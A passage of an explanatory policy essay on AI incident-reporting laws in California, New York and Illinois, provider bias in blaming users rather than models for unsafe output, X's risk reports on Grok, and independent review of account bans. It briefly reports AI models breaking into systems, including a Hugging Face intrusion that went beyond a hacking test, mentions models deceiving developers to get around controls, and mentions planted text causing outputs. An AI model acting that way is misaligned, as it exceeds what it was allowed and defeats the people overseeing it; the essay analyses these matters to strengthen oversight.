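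California also counts a case without casualties if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that reveals a much greater catastrophic risk. The rule excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. It clearly doesn't cover one stray port scan, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test of hacking skills and went far beyond what the testers intended.

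New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives providers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as an incident if that revealed an increased risk of critical harm, which would have made the cause part of the definition. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to resemble California's law. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. All three laws concern disasters and warnings of disasters, so even full compliance would reveal almost nothing about how providers assign blame in ordinary cases.

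### Judging one's own model

A provider that decides whether the user or the model caused an unsafe output has a stake in the answer. Suppose it loses $240 in subscription fees when it wrongly bans a customer, and $10,000 in engineering time when it wrongly blames the model. With *p* for the chance that the user is responsible, the provider saves money by blaming the user whenever

(1 − *p*) × 240 < *p* × 10,000

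which is true for any *p* above about 2.3%. A reviewer who considered both mistakes equally bad would require more than 50%. Nobody at the company has to be dishonest for this to happen. It is enough that managers count only the company's own costs.

X's risk reports show how self-assessment can go wrong. EU law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A company that leaves its model out of the assessment will attribute the remaining risk to users.

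Companies sometimes publish findings that hurt them. Anthropic withdrew its milder explanation of the break-ins by its models, and OpenAI described alerts its staff had underestimated. But these incidents had victims outside the company, and there was no customer to blame. Hugging Face had also gone public before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. When a provider closes an ordinary account over a port scan, usually only the provider and the customer know that the case exists.

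Outsiders can help by testing a product. Offlimits tested Grok and showed that the companies' assurances were wrong. The companies' lawyers had asked Offlimits for its account details, exact prompts and dates, which is a fair request from anyone trying to reproduce a fault. Such a test shows what a product can do today, but only someone with access to the stored session can establish what happened in a particular customer's case.

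OpenAI gave outsiders more access after the Hugging Face intrusion. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, reviewed how the models had behaved and were to publish their own report. The security company CrowdStrike also checked key findings, though OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Outside reviewers are a better safeguard against conclusions that merely suit the company when they can publish without its approval.

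A similar arrangement could work for account sanctions. An independent examiner could draw a random sample of bans, read the sessions under a duty of confidentiality and rerun some of them on the original model. The examiner would then publish the share of bans in which the model or planted text was the more likely cause, without naming customers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, but because the law is about catastrophic risk, those audits may never examine a closed account. An examiner also couldn't know for certain what a user intended, and one who depended on the provider for future work might hesitate to embarrass it.

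Courts can also decide who loses when evidence is missing. In Amsterdam, the judge held it against xAI and X that they had not sufficiently shown that their measures worked. A comparable rule for permanent bans would restore the account if the provider could not produce the session log it had relied on. Attackers would abuse this rule under zero data retention, where the customer has the only copy of the log and could withhold it. In those cases, the customer should have to produce the log, and the provider could keep blocking outside scans in the meantime.
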